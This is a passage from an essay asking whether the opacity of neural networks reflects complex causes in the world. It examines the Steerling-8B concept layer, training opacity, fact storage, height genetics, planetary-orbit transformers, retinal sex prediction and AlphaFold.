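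This may understate how much people could understand, because some weights make sense only as part of a group, just as no single multiplication in the clock network looks like addition. But there can also be too many readable weights for a person to take in. If 15 percent of the weights passed in a model with ten million nonzero weights, reading the 1.5 million descriptions at ten seconds each would take about two years of full-time work.

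### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that fills in missing words in blocks of 64. It left most of the network dense and added a concept layer just before the output. This layer splits the network's internal values, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of concepts that the network learned on its own and nobody has named, and r is the remainder. The last step of the network only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into the same three parts. In an invented example, the word "goal" might get three points from a concept labelled "football", one from unnamed concepts and half a point from the remainder.

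Guide Labs used software to tag millions of documents and merge the tags into just over 33,000 named concepts. People then rated how well labels fitted the words most typical of a concept, without knowing where the labels came from. They gave the software's labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. The model also has about 100,000 unnamed concepts. In its later versions, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one word, few enough for a person to read.

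To measure the cost of the layer, the company trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing. It reports a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. The lowest loss a model could reach with an amount of computing C roughly followed

L = A·C^α

For models that write from left to right, α was −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. A thousandfold increase in computing therefore lowered the loss by about 34 percent without the layer and 38 percent with it, so the layer's disadvantage shrank as computing increased.

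Madsen and colleagues think these figures are probably too favourable. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest models, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the later improvement look faster. The company used its small models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was worse, at 2.72. These results don't suggest that the penalty grows as models get larger, but they only weakly support any more exact claim.

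On seven standard tests, the basic version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8, which fits the company's description of its model as within about 10 percent of peers that used 2 to 16 times more computing. The best of them, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 67.3. After it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B fell further behind, scoring 33.6 percent on a different set of tests, where five similar models averaged 45.4. The peers also differ from it in their data and training methods, so these gaps don't measure how much the concept layer reduces the model's ability. The same model trained without the layer would be a fairer comparison.

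How much of a prediction bypasses the concepts matters just as much as the test scores. Guide Labs measures the share that passes through them as

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |r·W|)

where W holds the output weights for the word in question. The basic model scored 0.876, so about 12 percent bypassed the concepts. But this measure puts named and unnamed concepts together. A model would get the same score whether its named concepts supplied 80 percent of the total or 8 percent. At least 12 percent of Steerling-8B's predictions, measured in this way, bypasses the *named* concepts, and the true figure could be much higher.

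Guide Labs could have removed the remainder, r, which would have automatically raised the score to 1. It tried this in a smaller model, forcing everything through its concepts, but kept the remainder because the model lost too much ability. It therefore found a trade-off between ability and understandability, though a better list of concepts might reduce it.

Guide Labs chose these measures and tested its own model, so independent tests would be valuable. For one measure, another language model judged whether the words a concept promotes match its label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A more convincing check is to add a concept to the network's internal values and see whether the text changes to match. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After more training, the chosen concept's presence in the text scored 1.25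 out of 2 on average, up from 1.07. Without any intervention, the earlier model's text had scored 0.03.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the end of the calculation. A reader could learn that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the model used billions of other weights to identify the passage as being about football. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that carries hidden information about gender. They explicitly don't claim to have made the entire model understandable.

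### Opacity from the process of training

Understanding a finished network would not explain how training produced it. Stein and Raidl argue that this learning opacity comes from properties that networks in training share with complex natural systems, such as the atmosphere or populations of predators and prey.

Training starts from random weights, and how a program draws them can greatly affect the result. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the settings of the random draw altered the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. In another, it affected whether training settled on a solution at all. Training also involves feedback, because the adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of all the others and changes how they are adjusted at the next step. Training is sensitive to the data and their order, too. Researchers changed a single training picture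 so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the resulting network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test pictures.

Stein and Raidl conclude that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn. Removing them would turn training into something quite different, so some opacity may be impossible to remove. They make an exception for models built to be interpretable from the outset.

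If they are right, opacity can be permanent even when a complex subject isn't the cause. The clock network only had to add, but it also started from random weights and learned through the same kind of feedback. On this pessimistic view, opacity comes from how people build models but still can't be removed.

However, their argument is about how networks learn, and people can sometimes understand a finished network without being able to follow its training. Nobody could have predicted from the clock network's starting weights which values of k it would use, but Nanda and colleagues still worked out its method. OpenAI's sparse models also learned by many small adjustments to random weights, and some of their circuits are easy to follow.

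It's also doubtful that the opacity of training is irreducible. The angle-doubling rule was extremely sensitive to its starting value, yet a line of trigonometry explained why. Stein and Raidl ask for something more practical: that researchers can anticipate the general effects of a choice before they run the training. That kind of knowledge can grow, and some of the studies they cite on starting weights produced rules that developers now use routinely. Their argument is a good reason to expect that training will be hard to understand, but it doesn't show that part of it is impossible to understand.

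### How much of a language model is a list of facts

Even without superposition or the quirks of training, a language model would have to be large, because it must store so many facts. Many of them are arbitrary, in the sense that nothing else in the data determines them. A person's name, for instance, doesn't determine her date of birth. Specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so the dates of birth of a million people take about 15 million bits, and no program could store them in much less space. Such a list has a high Kolmogorov complexity, which comes from the world rather than from how the model is built.

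In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies and estimated that a network can store about two bits of such facts per weight. At that rate, a million birthdays would need about 7.5 million weights, and a network the size of Steerling-8B could hold about a billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. This estimate of capacity doesn't show what share of their weights real language models use for facts.

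A large share would not help Weinberger much. A telephone directory is long and has no short summary, but it is not mysterious, because each entry makes sense without the others. Likewise, if a language model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, a sufficient explanation is that its training data contained this fact and the model stored it. The fact is hard to find inside the network because of how it is stored. Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping facts in a separate database that the model searches, so that users can see which entry it found.

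Weinberger's view is more plausible for the patterns that lie between general rules and separate facts. English speakers say "strong tea" and "heavy rain" but hardly ever "heavy tea". Whether "that's brilliant" is praise or sarcasm can depend on who says it, to whom, in what tone and after what event, and each of these can change the effect of the others. Such patterns may be like the lamp with thirteen connected switches, whose behavior a machine could learn but nobody could sum up. If much of a language model consists of such patterns, it will stay hard to understand however neatly it stores them.

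Nobody knows how much of a model consists of patterns that people can't explain. The unnamed concepts and the remainder in Steerling-8B may contain many such patterns, or they may contain ordinary ones missing from Guide Labs' list. Guide Labs could learn more by adding named concepts and retraining the model. If the unnamed part kept shrinking and the model stayed as capable, much of what now looks inexplicable would turn out to be ordinary concepts that the list had missed.

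## Cases where the complexity of the model and of the world differ

It is hard to say whether a language model is more complicated than language, because nobody has an independent measure of how complicated language is. In some sciences, researchers know a good deal about the causes from other evidence, so they can check whether complex models go with complex causes. Examples include the study of height, planetary orbits, photographs of the retina and the shapes of proteins.

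### A readable sum over thousands of causes

Few human traits have as many known causes as height. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies of about 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. Each variant is a place in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA.

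To predict someone's height, geneticists add up the effects of the variants that the person carries:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂₁₁₁x₁₂₁₁₁

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j (0, 1 or 2), and βⱼ is the estimated change in height for each copy. The model works like the adding lamp, but with far more switches. At five seconds per variant, a clerk could work out one person's score in about 17 hours and understand every step. The sum is also easy to split into parts. *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies* uses a smaller score built from 3,198 variants and recalculates it with each chromosome left out in turn.

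Among people of European ancestry, the score accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in height. If the heights of people of the same sex have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the errors that remain have a standard deviation of

7 × √(1 − 0.4) ≈ 5.4 centimetres

so the score is often wrong by the width of a few fingers. A version with about 1.1 million variants reaches 45 percent, roughly the same as the average height of the person's parents. In other populations, the 12,111 variants account for only about 10 to 20 percent. Yengo and colleagues think this is mostly because populations differ in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring variants people inherit together. This matters because many of the 12,111 variants probably only mark the position of a nearby cause.

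The best evidence that the score tracks causes comes from comparing siblings. A child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a variant, so the comparison resembles a randomised experiment. Yengo and colleagues found that the score accounts for about a third of the variance in height between siblings, which differences in wealth or diet between families can't explain.

If genetic variants interacted strongly, a neural network might predict height better than a linear model, which adds up their separate effects. Pau Bellot, Gustavo de los Campos and Miguel Pérez-Enciso tested this in 2018 with genetic data on about 100,000 people in Britain. Networks did not outperform linear models by a sizeable margin on any of the five traits they tested, including height. However, 100,000 people may be too few for a network to learn weak interactions.

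The success of a sum doesn't show that the biology of growth is simple. Suppose height H depends in some tangled way on the activity of many genes, a₁, a₂ and so on, and that a person's variants change these activities by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Then

H(a + δ) ≈ H(a) + Σ (∂H/∂aⱼ)δⱼ

This formula leaves out the interactions between variants, which appear in terms containing products such as δ₁δ₂. If the changes are small enough, these terms hardly matter, and a plain sum predicts well even though the genes depend on each other in complicated ways.

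### Whether one person's height has a genetic explanation

In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an "omnigenic" hypothesis for many traits in the journal *Cell*. Under this hypothesis, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, but cells regulate their genes through such interconnected networks that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes a little. Together, these small indirect effects would account for most of the inherited variation.

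The height map only partly fits the omnigenic hypothesis. The regions around the 12,111 variants cover about 21 percent of the genome, yet among people of European ancestry they account for practically all of the variation in height that comes from common variants. Regions around randomly chosen variants accounted for only about 27 percent of it. Most of the genome therefore seems to contribute little, at least through common variants. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a fifth of the genome still contains a great many causes, and the hypothesis only concerns genes that are active in the right tissue.

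In 1987 Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels used the phrase "gloomy prospect" for the possibility that siblings differ mostly because of unsystematic accidents in their lives. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer extended the idea to genes in 2000. He expected researchers to find many small correlations between genes and behaviour, but thought that even a long list of them would rarely explain how people develop. He was writing about behaviour, but height is a useful test because it is strongly inherited and easy to measure.

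For many individual comparisons, the gloomy prospect seems right. Suppose two sisters differ at 4,000 of the variants, each worth half a millimetre. If 2,050 of these differences favour the older sister and 1,950 favour the younger, the older sister's score is 5 centimetres higher. Without ten of her advantages, it would still be 4.5 centimetres higher. "She inherited more of the variants that make people taller" is short and probably true, but it doesn't identify which variants made the difference. An explanation that did would have to list thousands of variants whose effects nearly cancel out.

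Some people's heights have a more specific explanation. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found a rare variant that shifts height by about 3.8 centimetres per copy. About one in 3,600 people in their British sample carries it. If only one of two siblings has this variant, it could account for most of the difference in their heights. In another gene region, rare variants shift height by up to 6.7 centimetres, while common variants near the same gene shift it by less than 3 millimetres.

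The same trait can have a short genetic explanation in one family but not in another. *Beyond Mendel* similarly contrasts mutations that "make or break" a trait, which classical genetics handles well, with ordinary variation between individuals, for which the assumptions of classical genetics are much too simple.

Turkheimer's pessimism applies less well to the general biology of height. The 12,111 variants cluster near genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth, and 25 of them are close to one such gene, *ACAN*. Yengo and colleagues could identify the same broad biological pathways in a study of only about 250,000 people. Hawkes and colleagues found that 85 percent of the rare variants they checked lay in the regions identified on the earlier map. (They also report 97 percent, but for wider regions that cover about 44 percent of the genome.) Geneticists can therefore offer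 what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, even when they can't explain why one sister is shorter than the other.

Height has an enormous number of causes of the kind Weinberger describes, and they may be heavily interdependent. Yet the best-known model of height just adds up the effects of 12,111 genetic variants, and every part of it is transparent. Hawkes and colleagues put the total heritability of height at about 80 percent, twice what those variants account for, but nobody has yet shown that a more complicated model of the same variants would account for the rest.

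### A hundred million weights for a one-line law

With planetary orbits, the mismatch is the other way round. The main cause of a planet's motion is the sun's gravity, and Newton's law describes it in one line:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict where planets would go next. It had 109 million weights and learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system.

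The network's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because planets move smoothly. For an orbit like the Earth's recorded once a week, using the last position as the prediction would give an R² of about 0.986. The network still did much better than such simple guesses, and it could also generate long orbits accurately.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. To find the law these predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend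 on distance. When they gave a model the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law for every sample.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained a network on records of games and then had it reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board often matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost some of the other information about the board.

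If astronomers before Newton had had the orbit network, it would have forecast the planets' motion very accurately, but nobody could have read its weights. By Weinberger's argument from success, the astronomers might have concluded that the motion had too many interacting causes for anyone to explain. They would have been wrong, just as someone would be wrong to infer from the clock network's 200,000 weights that addition is complicated.

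Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 labelled intervals, and at the start of training the labels of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. The network never learned the accurate map of space it would need to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added random errors to the inputs during training so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes.

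They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)Δt²/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. With a longer record, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler's laws would allow. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read each kind of quantity from the network's internal values, with 1 as a perfect score.

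| Past positions the network could see | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer record predicted more accurately, but its internal values represented the causal force less precisely. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that network.

Liu and colleagues describe the other version as having discovered Newton's force, which slightly overstates the result. In their simulations every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so no network could have learned how gravity depends on mass. And even if researchers can read the force from a network's internal values, the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues also discuss this limitation of such tests.

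Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did recover the full law, from a network that had much of Newton's mechanics built in. They used 30 years of data on the real movements of 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. A small neural network calculated the force between each pair of bodies. The program made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires, and divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number representing its mass, as the second law requires.

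After training the network, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the pushes alone. The program tried more than 100 million formulas, weighing accuracy against length, and the best was Newton's law of gravitation. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network, whose forecasts drifted off course after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 percent to 1.6 percent.

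This is a clear case in which removing opacity *improved* accuracy, and unlike Rudin's main argument, it doesn't depend on noisy data. But Lemos and colleagues stress that it worked only because of what they had built in, including spherical symmetry. Someone with only Vafa and colleagues' network would not have known which part to examine. So even when a phenomenon has a very short explanation, people may be unable to extract it from a model that predicts the phenomenon almost perfectly.

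### Men's and women's retinas

Weinberger imagined a network that finds signs of arthritis in the veins of a retinal scan. A real network found something almost as unexpected: signs of a patient's sex, which ophthalmologists hadn't known were visible in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that they had trained the network on such photographs from 284,335 patients. Among other things, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, so it would correctly rank 97 in 100 pairs of a man and a woman.

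In this case the network predicts a cause from its effects, since a person's sex affects the retina and not the reverse. The network's complexity is therefore at most evidence that sex leaves many small traces in the eye, not that sex has complicated causes. The same caution applies to any network that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms.

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the predictions. The maps highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula, at the centre of the retina. But they show only location, not whether the vessels matter because of their width, colour or branching pattern.

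Later studies looked for the features of retinal photographs that indicate a person's sex. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured features such as the angles of blood vessels and the colours around the optic disc in 112 healthy eyes. A readable regression on these features predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues tested their own network on photographs from a London eye hospital. It was right about 85 percent of the time for healthy eyes but only 69 percent of the time when disease affected the fovea, the small pit in the macula that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the fovea matters for the prediction, although disease may also change a photograph in other ways.

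Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues made the most systematic attempt, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2023. They trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, studied pictures showing what influenced it, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those also held up in a third. On average, the blood vessels in men's eyes were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. Testing on the third set was sensible, because 14 false hypotheses would produce 0.7 positive results on average at the usual 5 percent threshold.

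The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance before the training and significantly better afterwards. Within five years, people had learned to see some of what previously only a network could detect.

The explanation is still incomplete, since Yamashita's readable model would put about 22 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and Poplin's network only 3. (The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.) The gap might come from complicated combinations of features, but it might also have a duller source. Suppose that men's and women's eyes differ in many independent features, each following a bell curve, and that the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. For a model that adds up n such features,

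AUC = Φ(0.3√n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 13 features the AUC is 0.78, and with 79 it is 0.97. In that case nothing would be mysterious about the network. It would just be adding up more small differences than anyone has listed so far.

The five confirmed differences also do not explain why men's retinal vessels are longer. Sullivan's "link uncertainty" remains high because little evidence connects these differences to the biology of sex.

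The study is an example of what Duede calls using a network in the context of discovery. Researchers use the network only to decide where to look and then establish the result by other means, so its opacity does no harm. In his own example, from the mathematics of knots, researchers suspected that a number called the signature of a knot was connected to certain geometric measurements. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, so some connection had to exist. They checked which measurements affected the predictions most, narrowed these down to three, and used them to formulate a conjecture. A corrected version is now a theorem, and its proof doesn't depend on the network.

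### What AlphaFold has learned about proteins

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Boge reports in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that researchers know roughly 300,000 protein structures from experiments, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. But Boge, like Bowman of Folding@home, thinks this success does not explain why proteins fold as they do.

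In one sense, scientists already know the causes. Atoms in the chain attract and repel each other and the surrounding water, and a modest set of formulas describes these forces fairly well. In 2011 researchers in David Shaw's group used such formulas to simulate 12 small proteins, which repeatedly folded into roughly the right shapes. The difficulty is the amount of calculation. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. So protein folding looks more like rule 30 than the thirteen-switch lamp, because its rules are short but take an enormous number of steps to follow.

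AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure without following those steps. Besides the protein's own sequence, it uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in the folded protein and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one of the charges, the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species. A network that detects this pattern can infer that they touch without calculating any forces.

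Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold2 has learned some physics as well. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences, and found that its confidence score for each shape was a very good guide to how close that shape was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, which scores how stable a shape is, and that it needs evolutionary evidence mainly to find a good starting point.

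Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) reached a more negative conclusion. They compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold2 and seven other programs produce while making a prediction with experiments on how proteins fold. The shapes contained some information about the real folding process, but a trivial method that used facts such as chain length predicted that process better. The shapes also did not correlate with how fast proteins fold.

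These results can be reconciled, because a program could be good at judging finished shapes without modelling how a protein folds into them. Nobody trained AlphaFold2 to reproduce the folding process, so it's hardly surprising that its intermediate shapes don't match that process.

A more troubling test concerns AlphaFold3 and similar programs, which also predict how proteins bind to other molecules. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) altered an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket where ATP sits, first with ones too small to hold it in place and then with bulky ones that should have blocked the pocket. The programs often still put ATP in the same place, seemingly because their training data included many similar enzymes with ATP in that position. The test shows that a program can make correct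 predictions about natural proteins in a way that fails when someone changes the cause of binding, though it doesn't prove that AlphaFold2's scores for single proteins also lack a physical basis.

Boge gives another reason not to treat AlphaFold2's opacity as a sign of how complicated proteins are. He and Paul Grünke compare learned models with measuring instruments. Even manufacturers don't fully know how their instruments work in detail, and combining a few parts from different makers adds uncertainty. An instrument with few parts can therefore be opaque, so complexity isn't the only source of opacity. Boge says the same of rather small neural networks, in which it is often unclear at first what the individual units contribute.

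The comparison also suggests that people can trust an opaque model by continually checking it and reducing its uncertainties, as physicists do with their instruments. Duede mentions protein folding as a case where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings in their own right, so its opacity does become a problem. I think the problem is fairly small when a laboratory can check the structure by experiment. It is larger for altered or newly designed proteins, because a model that has done well on natural proteins may not do as well on these.

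### What can be inferred from a successful model

If a model predicts new cases well, its recorded inputs must contain at least enough information to predict the outcome that well, for cases like those in the test. This is true even if no one can explain how the model works. For example, we learned from Poplin's network that men's and women's retinas differ, though no one could yet say how.

The amount of computation a model uses can also be informative. AlphaFold2, like a network that forecasts the weather in minutes, must have learned a shortcut, in this case from the sequences of related proteins to a protein's final shape. The existence of that shortcut is a discovery about proteins that didn't require understanding the network's weights.

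A model's size sets only an upper limit on the complexity of the pattern it captures, because a large network can implement a short rule. The orbit network's 109 million weights are consistent with a law that fits on one line. Weinberger needs a lower limit, which a large model can't provide however well it predicts.

To infer that the causes themselves are many and complex, researchers would need further evidence:

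- Much simpler models predict new cases noticeably worse, even after a serious search for good ones.
- The parts of the model correspond to separate factors in the world.
- Changing those factors changes the outcome, according to an experiment or something close to one.

The height score comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the study compared siblings and included so many people. But the number of variants the score needs depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. When Yengo and colleagues increased their sample of Europeans from 2.5 to 4 million, the number of variants rose from 7,020 to 9,863, but the share of variance the score accounted for rose by less than 2.7 percentage points.

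The best evidence here for the world-complexity view comes from a readable model, which is awkward for that view. The second condition is very hard to meet with an opaque model, because people don't know what its parts stand for. Researchers could still use an opaque model as a benchmark. For example, they could fit a readable model to every known difference between men's and women's retinas and compare its accuracy with a network's on the same photographs. If the network stayed much more accurate even as they added more features and simple combinations of them, it would become more likely that the network depends on patterns too complicated for anyone to list.
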